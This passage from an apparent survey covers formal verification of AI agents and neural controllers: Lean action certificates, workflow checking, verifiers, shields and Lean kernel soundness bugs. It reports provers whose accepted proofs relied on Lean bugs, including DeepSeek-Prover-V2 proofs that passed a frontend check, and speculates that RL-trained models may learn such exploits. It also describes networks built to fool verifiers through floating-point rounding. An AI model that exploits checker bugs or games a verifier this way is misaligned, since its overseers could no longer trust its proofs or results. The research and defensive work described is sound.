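A monitor's approval can also be a Lean proof that others can check later. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) defines a certificate for a single action that contains the action and its arguments, the states before and after it, and three proofs. The proofs show that the precondition held in the first state, that executing the action in that state gives the second state, and that the postcondition holds for the change between them.

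A trajectory certificate is a list of certificates for single actions, with a proof that each action starts in the state where the previous one ended. Lean rejects the list if any step fails. The runtime checks an action's precondition, carries the action out, checks the postcondition, and only then issues the action's certificate. The trajectory certificate is therefore a verified record of what the agent did, and can't be used to approve a plan in advance.

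Koomullil tested the checks with an agent that managed files in a sandbox. Because GPT-5 refused more than 95% of the malicious instructions meant to trick the agent, Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the runs. The Lean-based checks blocked 12, and a list of forbidden patterns blocked five. Neither blocked any of six legitimate actions that deleted or changed files.

The six unsafe actions that got through did not break any of the rules for their tasks, and the proofs had no errors. Five were deletions in a task that allowed up to five, and the checks stopped a sixth deletion. The other moved a recently modified file in a task whose rules set no age limit for moving files. Koomullil had aimed to block at least 95% of the unsafe actions, and reaching that target would have required different rules.

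### Verifying the instructions instead of the actions

Many agents follow a workflow instead of writing a plan of exact tool calls. A workflow is a set of steps, such as "find the cause of the bug" and "check the fix", and the language model decides how to carry out each one. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) represents such workflows in Lean and checks them in three layers.

The first layer checks the structure and can detect, for instance, a step that reads a variable no earlier step has written. The second layer gives each step preconditions and postconditions, which a language model writes from the instructions. It then checks that earlier steps establish everything a later one needs. The third layer examines a completed run to find the step that went wrong, using Lean where possible and otherwise ordinary programs or a language model as a judge.

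The second layer can find mistakes that are easy to miss. In one workflow for repairing software, every step started without the earlier conversation, so the step that checked the fix lacked details it needed from the step that made it. Another workflow was supposed to judge each answer to a multiple-choice question independently, but it kept earlier judgements in view, where they could influence later ones.

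The second layer depends on an assumption called LLMExec. If Π is the information available before a step, and Π satisfies the step's preconditions, then the model can produce a result Π′ that satisfies its postconditions:

Π ⊨ pre → ∃Π′. Π′ = LLM(step, Π) ∧ Π′ ⊨ post.

This means only that the step can succeed. Under LLMExec, a workflow with the step "fix the bug" can pass even if the model rarely fixes the bug. Hill and colleagues set a much stronger condition for an action handler, which must produce the right state every time.

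To test whether the check is useful, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 40 workflows. For each of two benchmarks, they randomly chose three workflows that passed the second layer and three that failed it. Five other language models used these workflows on 50 hard software problems and 100 questions about AI papers.

| Benchmark | Passing workflows (%) | Failing workflows (%) | Difference (points) |
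|---|---|---|---|
| Software problems | 58.27 | 43.47 | 14.80 |
| Questions about papers | 36.60 | 27.53 | 9.07 |

The average difference was 11.94 percentage points, which is evidence that the check can help choose between workflows before running them. The evidence is limited because each benchmark compares only three workflows with three others, and running them on more models or problems doesn't change that. If passing the check had nothing to do with performance, all three passing workflows would still beat all three failing ones one time in 20.

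The comparison also can't show that the defects caused the lower scores. The passing workflows for software problems typically had better retry loops and more precise descriptions of their variables, so a carefully written workflow may be more likely both to pass the check and to perform well. A stronger test would be to repair only the defects that Lean found in the failing workflows, then rerun those workflows.

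Errors in the conditions the language model wrote probably don't explain the result. The researchers reviewed all 1,460 conditions by hand and found 36 mistakes, most of which made a condition too weak. Correcting the mistakes didn't change which workflows passed. Workflows that failed the check still solved 43% of the software problems.

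## What can be proved about a controller that was learned?

A controller is a policy for a physical system. It reads sensors and decides, for example, how hard a car should brake. Many controllers are now neural networks, which nobody can check the way one checks a plan, by reading the preconditions and effects of each action. A network is made of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights learned in training, adds up the results, and then usually applies a simple function such as relu(z) = max(z, 0). No single weight represents "the car ahead is close", so a proof has to cover the arithmetic as a whole.

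Most of these proofs establish an input-output property. For a network N, a set of inputs D and a set of acceptable outputs S, it has the form

∀x ∈ D. N(x) ∈ S.

Suppose a network advises pilots on how to avoid collisions. D might contain every situation in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and S every output except "clear of conflict". The property covers one decision at a time, so it doesn't by itself show that a whole flight is safe.

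### Bounds and cases

The cheapest method is to work out an interval for each neuron. Take a tiny network in which two neurons both compute relu(x), and the output is their difference:

y = relu(x) − relu(x).

The output y is always 0. But if x is in [0, 1], each neuron's value is also in [0, 1], and subtracting one interval from the other gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. A verifier that uses these bounds can't prove that y is at most ½, because the intervals don't record that both neurons have the same input. The bounds are correct but too loose, so the verifier has to answer "unknown". *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls such methods sound but incomplete, meaning they never approve a false property but can fail to prove a true one.

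Carrying formulas through the network instead of intervals gives tighter bounds. On [0, 1], relu(x) is just x, so the output y is x − x = 0 and the proof succeeds. On [−1, 1], relu bends at 0, so no single line matches it, but it lies between the lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2. Subtracting these bounds shows that y is between −½ and ½, which is tighter than the interval result but doesn't prove that y is 0.

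An exact method splits the problem at the bend. If x ≥ 0, both neurons return x, and if x < 0, both return 0. The difference is 0 in both cases, and together they cover every input, so the property holds. Verifiers combine splitting with bounds in a procedure called branch and bound, which computes bounds, splits a case only if its bounds are too loose, and repeats. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the leading verifier can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

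A network with n such neurons has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of a well-known collision-avoidance network. Good bounds rule out most of these cases at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so some networks will probably always take too long to verify.

### How large a network can be

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with Claude Code, settled 3,108.

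These are α,β-CROWN's results on five of the 24 sets of problems:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | Stable flight | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Suitable turn advice | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if pixels change slightly | 123 | 0 | 200 |
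| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label if pixels change slightly | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label if pixels change slightly | 18 | 0 | 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier proved every property of VGG-16, though some allow only a single pixel to change. It settled a much smaller share of the problems for the vision transformers, which are about two thousand times smaller. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operations, and these had already been cut down to two or three layers for the test. The people who set the problems had also removed the images that a basic method could verify, so a random sample would have been easier. Language models are transformers with billions of parameters, so these methods are still far from proving much about the model behind a tool-using agent.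 Controllers tend to be much smaller and have only a few inputs.

The transformer results also show how hard it is to judge a verifier. Another tool, ACT, answered "proved" for all 200 problems and won that part of the competition. Under the rules, such an answer counts unless a tool finds a valid counterexample, and none did. Nobody knows whether ACT's 77 extra answers are right. Elsewhere in the main track, ACT received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received 94.

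### Verifiers that show their work

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extends the Marabou verifier to output a proof object, so that the answer "proved" can be checked too. The proof is a tree. Each branching point splits the problem into cases based on one neuron, and each leaf shows that its case is impossible.

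Their small example has two neurons in a row:

h = relu(x₁ − x₂), y = relu(−2h),

where x₁ is in [2, 3] and x₂ is in [−1, 1]. The property is that y is never between 0.25 and 0.5. Consider the leaf where both neurons are active, meaning that relu returns its input unchanged. Let b be the input to the second neuron, which must then be at least 0. In this case h = x₁ − x₂ and b = −2h. Adding suitable multiples of these equations gives

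b = −2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ −2·2 + 2·1 = −2,

which contradicts b ≥ 0. The leaf stores only the multipliers. A checker adds up the equations with those multipliers and compares the result with the bounds, so it doesn't have to search for anything. A theorem called Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

Isac and colleagues tested this on 113 properties of the collision-avoidance networks that Marabou had reported as true. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, of which 77 failed the check, probably because of rounding errors. A more precise solver confirmed each of the 77 in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right even though its proofs for 16 of the properties contained errors. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, though the researchers had to switch off some of Marabou's faster techniques.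 The proofs also don't cover the simplifications Marabou makes before it starts.

The checker could be wrong too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, as the verifier does. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. Their version uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that when it accepts a leaf's multipliers, the constraints at that leaf have no solution. They also proved some facts about how the checker handles the tree, but left a proof of the whole program for later. The exact checker is slower than the C++ one.

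Proof size is the main obstacle, as it is for certificates that a planning problem has no solution. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and so the size of the tree, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a long-term goal.

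### From one decision to a whole drive

To prove that a car never leaves the road, one has to combine a property of the network with a model of how the car moves. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide the work into two proofs:

ψ(N) and ∀f. ψ(f) → Safe(f).

A neural network verifier proves that the network N has the property ψ. A proof assistant proves that the car is safe with any controller f that has this property, so the safety proof doesn't depend on the network's internals.

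In their example, a car drives along a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. At each step the network receives the latest sensor reading s′ and the previous one s, and its output is added to the car's sideways velocity. The property ψ is that for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25,

|N(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

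So the network may choose anything within 1.25 of −2s′ + s. To see why this is enough, suppose the car starts at rest in the middle of the road with no wind. Its position changes at each step by its velocity plus the wind. Substituting the network's output into this rule makes the old position, velocity and wind cancel out, and the next position is

(change in wind) − 2e′ + e + d,

where e′ and e are the errors in the two readings and d is the network's deviation from −2s′ + s. These terms are at most 1, 0.5, 0.25 and (not quite) 1.25 in size. The car therefore stays less than 3 units from the middle, and the next reading is below 3 + 0.25 = 3.25. That is within the range ψ covers, so the argument applies again at the next step, and by induction at every step after it.

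Daggitt and colleagues proved this in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra. They also proved in Rocq, using a continuous-time model, that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely. Their language, Vehicle, translates a single statement of ψ for both the verifier and the proof assistant, so both use the same version. The proof still depends on the verifier's result for the network and on the stated limits for the wind and the sensor.

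Other tools analyse the network and the physics together by computing a region that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. This takes less human effort, but the guarantee usually covers only a limited time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that this time is often only seconds, whereas a cruise control must be safe for a trip of any length.

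### Proving which actions are safe

Differential dynamic logic is a logic for systems that combine a program with continuous motion. Its programs can contain differential equations as well as tests, choices and loops. The formula [α]P means that P holds after every possible run of the program α, and the program α* repeats α any number of times. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic.

Teuber and colleagues use the example of a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. To put numbers on it, let g be the gap in metres and v the speed in metres per second at which the gap is closing. The controller picks an acceleration a once a second, and the strongest braking is a = −5. The statement to prove is

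start → [(choose a; drive for one second)*] g > 0.

At full braking, the car needs v²/10 metres to stop closing in. The loop invariant is therefore g > v²/10. Suppose a leaves the car still closing in after a second. By then it has used up v + a/2 metres and its closing speed is v + a, so the invariant still holds if

g > v + a/2 + (v + a)²/10.

With a = −5, the right-hand side simplifies to v²/10, so full braking is allowed whenever the invariant holds, and the car always has at least one safe choice. At v = 10 and g = 22, it may also keep its speed, which requires more than 20 metres, but it may not accelerate at a = 2, which requires more than 25.4 metres.

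A rule like this, which permits a range of safe actions without choosing among them, is called a control envelope. The proof covers every controller that stays inside the envelope, so the network can learn which permitted actions give a smooth ride or save fuel.

**Shielding** enforces the envelope while the car is driving. A small program, the shield, tests each action the network proposes and replaces a forbidden one with a safe one, here full braking. A method called ModelPlex derives the test from the proof in differential dynamic logic. The network needs no proof and could even be malicious. A monitor for tool calls can often refuse a call, but a moving car has to do something, so its shield needs a fallback action that is proved safe. The condition on g forbids any action after which braking would come too late. The monitor in the Spanner domain had no such lookahead, so it let the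 worker walk past a spanner.

The proof guarantees that the gap never closes, assuming that the brakes are as strong as modeled, the measurements are right, the shield runs on time and the car in front keeps its speed. It covers only safety. If the network keeps outputting commands to accelerate, the shield will keep braking, and the ride will be safe but unpleasant.

Nathan Fulton and André Platzer applied the idea to learning in 2018, in a method they called justified speculative control. A reinforcement learning agent improves by trying actions, some of which may be dangerous. Their method restricts the agent to actions inside the envelope for as long as the car moves as the model predicts. A second monitor checks this by comparing each observed movement with the prediction. If they differ, for instance because the car in front has braked, the proof no longer applies, and the agent may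 speculate by trying other actions to get back to a situation that the model describes. Safety is guaranteed during training as well as afterwards, but only while the model is accurate.

Teuber and colleagues instead prove in advance that the network never leaves the envelope. The property to check is

invariant(g, v) → allowed(g, v, N(g, v)).

If this holds for every g and v, the safety proof for the envelope also applies to the network, for a drive of any length, and the car doesn't need a shield to correct the network's choices. The guarantee relies on the same physical assumptions as the shield's, but it now also depends on the neural network verifier. The proof fails if the network breaks the rule in even one state that satisfies the invariant.

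The condition contains the square of v + a, but most neural network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The researchers' solution, Mosaic, divides the problem into pieces, approximates the curved conditions with linear ones, and reasons exactly about regions where the approximation produces a possible counterexample. They used it on cruise control, steering and aircraft collision avoidance. For the aircraft networks, they proved safety over unlimited time in some scenarios, and in others they found all the regions where the network's advice was unsafe. A list of these regions is useful for retraining the network or deciding when a backup controller should take over.

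Daggitt and colleagues note that Teuber and colleagues joined their two proofs by hand. KeYmaera X checked one proof and a neural network verifier checked the other, but no program checked that the two fit together.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Nearly all of these proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers. A computer runs it with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, and some change the order between runs.

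In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that an attacker can exploit this. They added neurons like the sum above to a network that recognises handwritten digits, so that it would give wrong answers only on some computers. One version got 98.11% of the test images right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another version's accuracy depended on how many images it processed at once. With the same graphics processor and software, it got 0.11% right one at a time and 98.11% right in batches of ten.

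The researchers then ran eight verifiers on the altered networks. All eight detected the version that depended on the batch size, but none detected a version that misbehaved at a precision other than the verifier's. They also missed a version that reacted to a very rare order of addition, although that order never came up in the researchers' own tests. The verifiers had correctly bounded the function over real numbers, but the computer runs a different function because it rounds.

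An attacker designed these networks to fail, and in an ordinary network the differences are usually tiny. Proving a slightly stronger property, such as a bound of 1.24 instead of 1.25 for the car in the crosswind, allows for small differences, but only if there is also a proven limit on how far the floating-point output can be from the output under real-number arithmetic. Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier has to follow the exact precision, rounding and order of operations on the machine that will run the network, which is practical only if these are fixed. A shield avoids part of the problem because it tests the number the network actually produced, but rounding can affect the shield's own calculation.

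The VNN-COMP organisers face the same gap when they judge counterexamples. In 2026 they ran each one through a fixed version of a standard program. If the output missed the required range by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but the organisers didn't use the result to penalise a verifier that had reported the property as true.

### Proofs about the learning algorithm

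A proof that a learning algorithm works is different from a proof about the controller it produced, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, the reinforcement learning algorithm Q-learning keeps a table estimating the long-term reward for each action in each state. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that these estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1. Their theorem requires a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and an algorithm that tries every action in every state infinitely often.

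No real training run meets the last condition. The theorem describes a limit, so after a million steps the table may still lead the controller to take a dangerous action in a state that rarely came up. The theorem also doesn't apply when a neural network replaces the table, as in most modern systems.

A perfectly trained policy is optimal only for the reward it was trained on. If that reward subtracts 10 points for a collision and 1 point for each second of delay, the optimal policy will collide if that is the only way to avoid an 11-second delay. One could correctly prove both that training converges to this policy and that the policy is unsafe.

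Some convergence proofs are now machine-checked. In 2021, Koundinya Vajjha and colleagues published Rocq proofs for value iteration and policy iteration, two standard algorithms that calculate a policy from known probabilities. Schäffeler's verified algorithm in Isabelle also starts from known probabilities, but it comes with a limit on how far the policy it returns can be from the best one, which is closer to a guarantee about the result. If the probabilities are wrong, that limit may not hold on the real system.

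An input-output proof applies to one finished set of weights, and it holds however those weights were produced, even if the training algorithm was faulty. Further training changes the weights, so the verifier has to start again. A shield's proof still holds after retraining because it doesn't depend on the weights.

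## How far can an accepted proof be trusted?

When Lean accepts a proof that a plan works, its kernel has checked a proof object for one formal statement. The guarantee that the plan works in the domain model also depends on the trusted base, which is everything unproven that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

### The trusted base

Suppose the theorem is that "pick up a, put a on b" leads from s₀ to a state where a is on b. Someone who relies on it has to trust six things:

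1. The statement. It might omit the requirement that each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes.
2. The definitions behind the statement. If someone had defined on(a, b) as "a is not on the table", the theorem would look the same, but "pick up a" alone would reach the goal.
3. The axioms. If they contradict each other, every statement has a proof.
4. The kernel. A bug could make it accept an invalid proof.
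5. The compiler and runtime system that turn the kernel's source code into a running program. If the proof itself is going to run as a plan, its compiler or extractor belongs here too.
6. The hardware. A memory fault could change the result, though the same fault is very unlikely to recur on a second computer.

Lean's logic is one of the safer parts. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translated standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms. Those axioms say that "inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sets, exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) proves that Lean and set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural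 numbers. Claims about finite plans can be written as such statements. Because of this equivalence, a contradiction in Lean's logic would also be a contradiction in a set theory that logicians have studied for decades.

The software around the logic is less safe. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying the check marks of a finished proof beside a few lines of nonsense. The trick exploited a bug in the function that cuts pieces out of text, not a bug in the kernel.

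Users can also enlarge the trusted base on purpose. Lean's native_decide command checks a statement by running compiled code, and Lean then accepts the result as an axiom. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that compiler bugs have led to proofs of contradictions this way.

### Small, independent checkers

In the late 1960s, the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed Automath, an early system for writing proofs in full so that a computer could check them. The de Bruijn criterion, named after him, is that a proof assistant should produce proof objects that a small, independent program can check. Anyone who distrusts the official checker can then write another. Lean meets the criterion by exporting its proof objects in a format that other programs can read, including nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

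Isabelle and the related HOL systems usually don't store proof objects. They don't need to, because a theorem is a type of data that only the kernel's functions can create. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that this approach is safer and uses less memory. Systems that store proof objects tend to build complicated features, such as recursive data types, into their kernels. Isabelle and HOL derive these features outside the kernel from a few axioms, so a mistake in the derivation can't cause a contradiction. Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

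### Lean bug 14576

Paulson was writing about a bug that had come to light that week. The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, will eventually produce 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains what went wrong.

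The bug was a missing type check. Lean lets users define a type that contains itself inside another type, such as a tree with a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. Arguments that the definition never used disappeared in this step, so the kernel didn't check them and could accept one of the wrong type. De Moura classes this as a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's theory.

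The bug could have produced a false proof of any theorem, but was unlikely to do so by accident. Lean's frontend, which translates what users write into proof objects, checks these arguments itself, so proofs written in the usual way were not at risk. A false proof had to come from a program that bypassed the frontend and sent a definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the arguments that Lean failed to check, but its older version had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The Collatz proof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its author had copied that part of the official kernel's design.

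The Lean developers had a fix an hour after the report and released it the same day. They then added tests for the exploit and a stricter check on nested types, and their online proof-checking service began to run nanoda by default. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI system specialised in security to find several more mistakes in the kernel. Nanoda caught all of them, which answers Paulson's point about independent checkers. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three more soundness bugs that AI testing had found by September.

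De Moura rejected a proposal to stop users from running programs that access Lean's kernel directly. Someone who wants to submit a false proof could also edit Lean's compiled files or the computer's memory, so the kernel has to catch bad definitions by itself, in a separate process.

AI agents might also exploit such bugs without anyone asking them to. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had seen no case of this by December 2026. One side of a public bet, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, expects it to happen because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report a milder precedent, in which at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a frontend bug that made Lean report success even though the kernel hadn't checked a theorem. A model doesn't need to intend any of this, because if training rewards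 whatever the checker accepts, it also rewards exploits the model finds by chance.

### Which check catches which failure

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends stricter checks for them.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
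|---|---|---|
| Rebuild from the source files | Code that doesn't compile, or compiles only with files left over from an earlier build | Added axioms |
| List the axioms | Added axioms, gaps marked "sorry", reliance on compiled code | Misleading definitions |
| Replay everything through the kernel in a new process | Theorems that the kernel never checked | Bugs in the kernel |
| Compare with a fixed statement | A theorem the prover has changed | Errors in the fixed statement |
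| Run a second checker | Bugs in the official kernel | Bugs in both checkers |
| Have a person read the statement and definitions | A theorem about the wrong thing | Invalid proofs |

"Sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Stein and colleagues used several of these checks on their generalized plans.

*What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous Sonny, tests such checks on seven small Lean files. All seven compile, though five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and a sixth labels 1 as prime. Listing the axioms exposed two of the six fakes, and a kernel replay exposed a third, which had skipped the kernel. The other three changed the meaning of a definition or a type, so they passed every automated check, including a second kernel, and could be caught only by reading the files.

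A tool called Comparator can stop a prover from changing the theorem. The user writes a challenge file with gaps for the prover to fill. In an example from de Moura, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the prover has to supply a number called "large", such as 38, and a proof that 37 < large. Comparator checks the solution against the original challenge file. But it can still accept a false proof if the kernel has a bug, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that bug 14576 was exploitable even with Comparator.

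A claim about which axioms a proof uses should specify the version of Lean, because the answer can change even when the proof's text does not. *The Footprint Moved*, from Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, describes a recheck of the site's 26 Lean files. With Lean 4.36.0, eight theorems depended on the axiom of choice, although the site had said they did not. The theorems were still correct, and their statements and proofs in the files had not changed. Lean had started to use a different library proof of a fact about numbers, and that proof relied on choice.

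### What "checked in Lean" means

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, many of them with Lean code. In the Xena Project post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains how to interpret such code. He gives the share of papers with Lean code as around 45% in one place, but elsewhere he counts 290 of them, which is 40%.

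Buzzard asks four questions about Lean code, especially if AI wrote it: whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. When Buzzard wrote, nobody had answered all four questions for many of the OpenAI papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect any would fail.

The first question matters even when nobody is trying to cheat. In about 38 of the 290 papers, the Lean code doesn't state the main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but readers could easily assume that it did.

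Checking a theorem's statement can take a long time. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions a reader needs to check. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who had checked all of them carefully, and considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense because a mistake in the definition of one of the groups would probably make the classification false, and therefore impossible to prove. But a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove wouldn't be caught this way.

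Compiling the code can be difficult too. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

Even a complete Lean proof of the right theorem doesn't validate the written proof that comes with it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) find that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written one. The theorem can still be correct, but readers can't rely on every step of the written proof. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No program can therefore translate every text faithfully, though a person can still check a particular statement.

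People can practise this with a game from *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor. A language model writes two Lean versions of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and the players have to find the error. The guide notes that learning to read Lean takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it.

### Faults in the statements

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for bad statements in five Lean benchmarks used to compare AI provers. Their programs examined 13 versions of these benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total, and raised 4,833 warnings. Many problems appear in several versions, and many warnings were only about possible errors, so these totals don't give an error rate. But in 398 cases, the programs found a definite fault. Half of these were axioms in one benchmark, and a prover could cite them instead of proving anything.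 Another 79 were statements with counterexamples.

Many warnings concerned Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Every function in Lean has to return a value, so 2/0 is 0, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0. These conventions can make a plan's specification useless. Suppose a robot starts with f units of fuel, its plan uses u units, and the specification requires f − u ≥ 0. If f and u are natural numbers, every plan satisfies this, including one that uses 100 units when the robot has 3. The specification should require u ≤ f.

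Such faults can change benchmark scores in either direction. The researchers took 20 problems that had definite faults and were unprovable as written, and corrected them by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Other statements were too weak, and provers scored lower on a corrected version of the ProofNet benchmark.

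Language models can help find formal statements that don't match the original problem, but they raise many false alarms. On a test set of 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. A person still has to decide whether a statement matches the problem.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

A second checker lowers the risk from kernel bugs, but proving a checker correct can rule out a whole class of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, October 2026) announced con-leche, a Lean checker written in Lean. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that all of it can be read as true statements about sets. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one. It takes only about 100 seconds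 to check Lean's main mathematical library.

Breitner first tried having the checker justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. This would have avoided the need to prove anything about the checker as a whole, but the extra work made it too slow. In November 2026, people used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The official Lean kernel checks con-leche's proof, but the compiler and runtime used to run con-leche could still contain bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so running both checkers gives good protection. Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, goes further because its correctness proof extends to the machine code.

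Two other projects verify checkers together with the theory behind them. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean formalises Lean's type theory and aims to prove that a checker closely modelled on the official kernel implements it correctly. When bug 14576 was discovered, the proof didn't yet cover the part of the checker that contained the bug, and de Moura expects that completing the proof for that part would have exposed it. By December, Breitner had heard that AI had completed the theory, but nobody had published the result. MetaCoq, a project by Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, produced a verified checker for a large part of Rocq in 2020. Its proof assumes that every well-typed Rocq program finishes running, a property that implies the logic is consistent.

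Con-leche's proof also assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. No amount of work would remove the need for such an assumption.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, such as Lean's logic, and let □P mean "T proves P". T can express □P because a proof is data, and T can represent data as numbers. To prove its own soundness, T would have to prove □P → P for every P, so that whatever it proves is true. In 1955, Martin Löb proved that this is possible only for statements that T can prove anyway:

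If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The proof uses three facts about □. If T proves A, it also proves □A, because it can check that proof of A. T proves that □(A → B) and □A imply □B. T also proves □A → □□A. The proof also needs a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → P, which means roughly "if T proves this sentence, then P". Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct such self-referring sentences.

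Now suppose T proves □P → P.

1. Since L implies □L → P, T proves that □L implies □(□L → P), and therefore that □L and □□L together imply □P.
2. □L implies □□L, so T proves □L → □P.
3. Combining this with □P → P, T proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and therefore also □L.
5. From □L and □L → P, T proves P.

If P is a contradiction, □P → P means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this, it also proves the contradiction. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, 1931) or its own soundness. An inconsistent system can prove both, because it can prove anything, so such a proof wouldn't be good evidence of either.

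### Agents that rely on proofs

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that Löb's theorem causes a problem for an agent that acts only on proofs. Suppose a planning program takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal. The program evaluates whether to replace itself with a faster one that follows the same rule and also uses T. The original program can't predict which actions its successor will choose, only that each will come with a proof.

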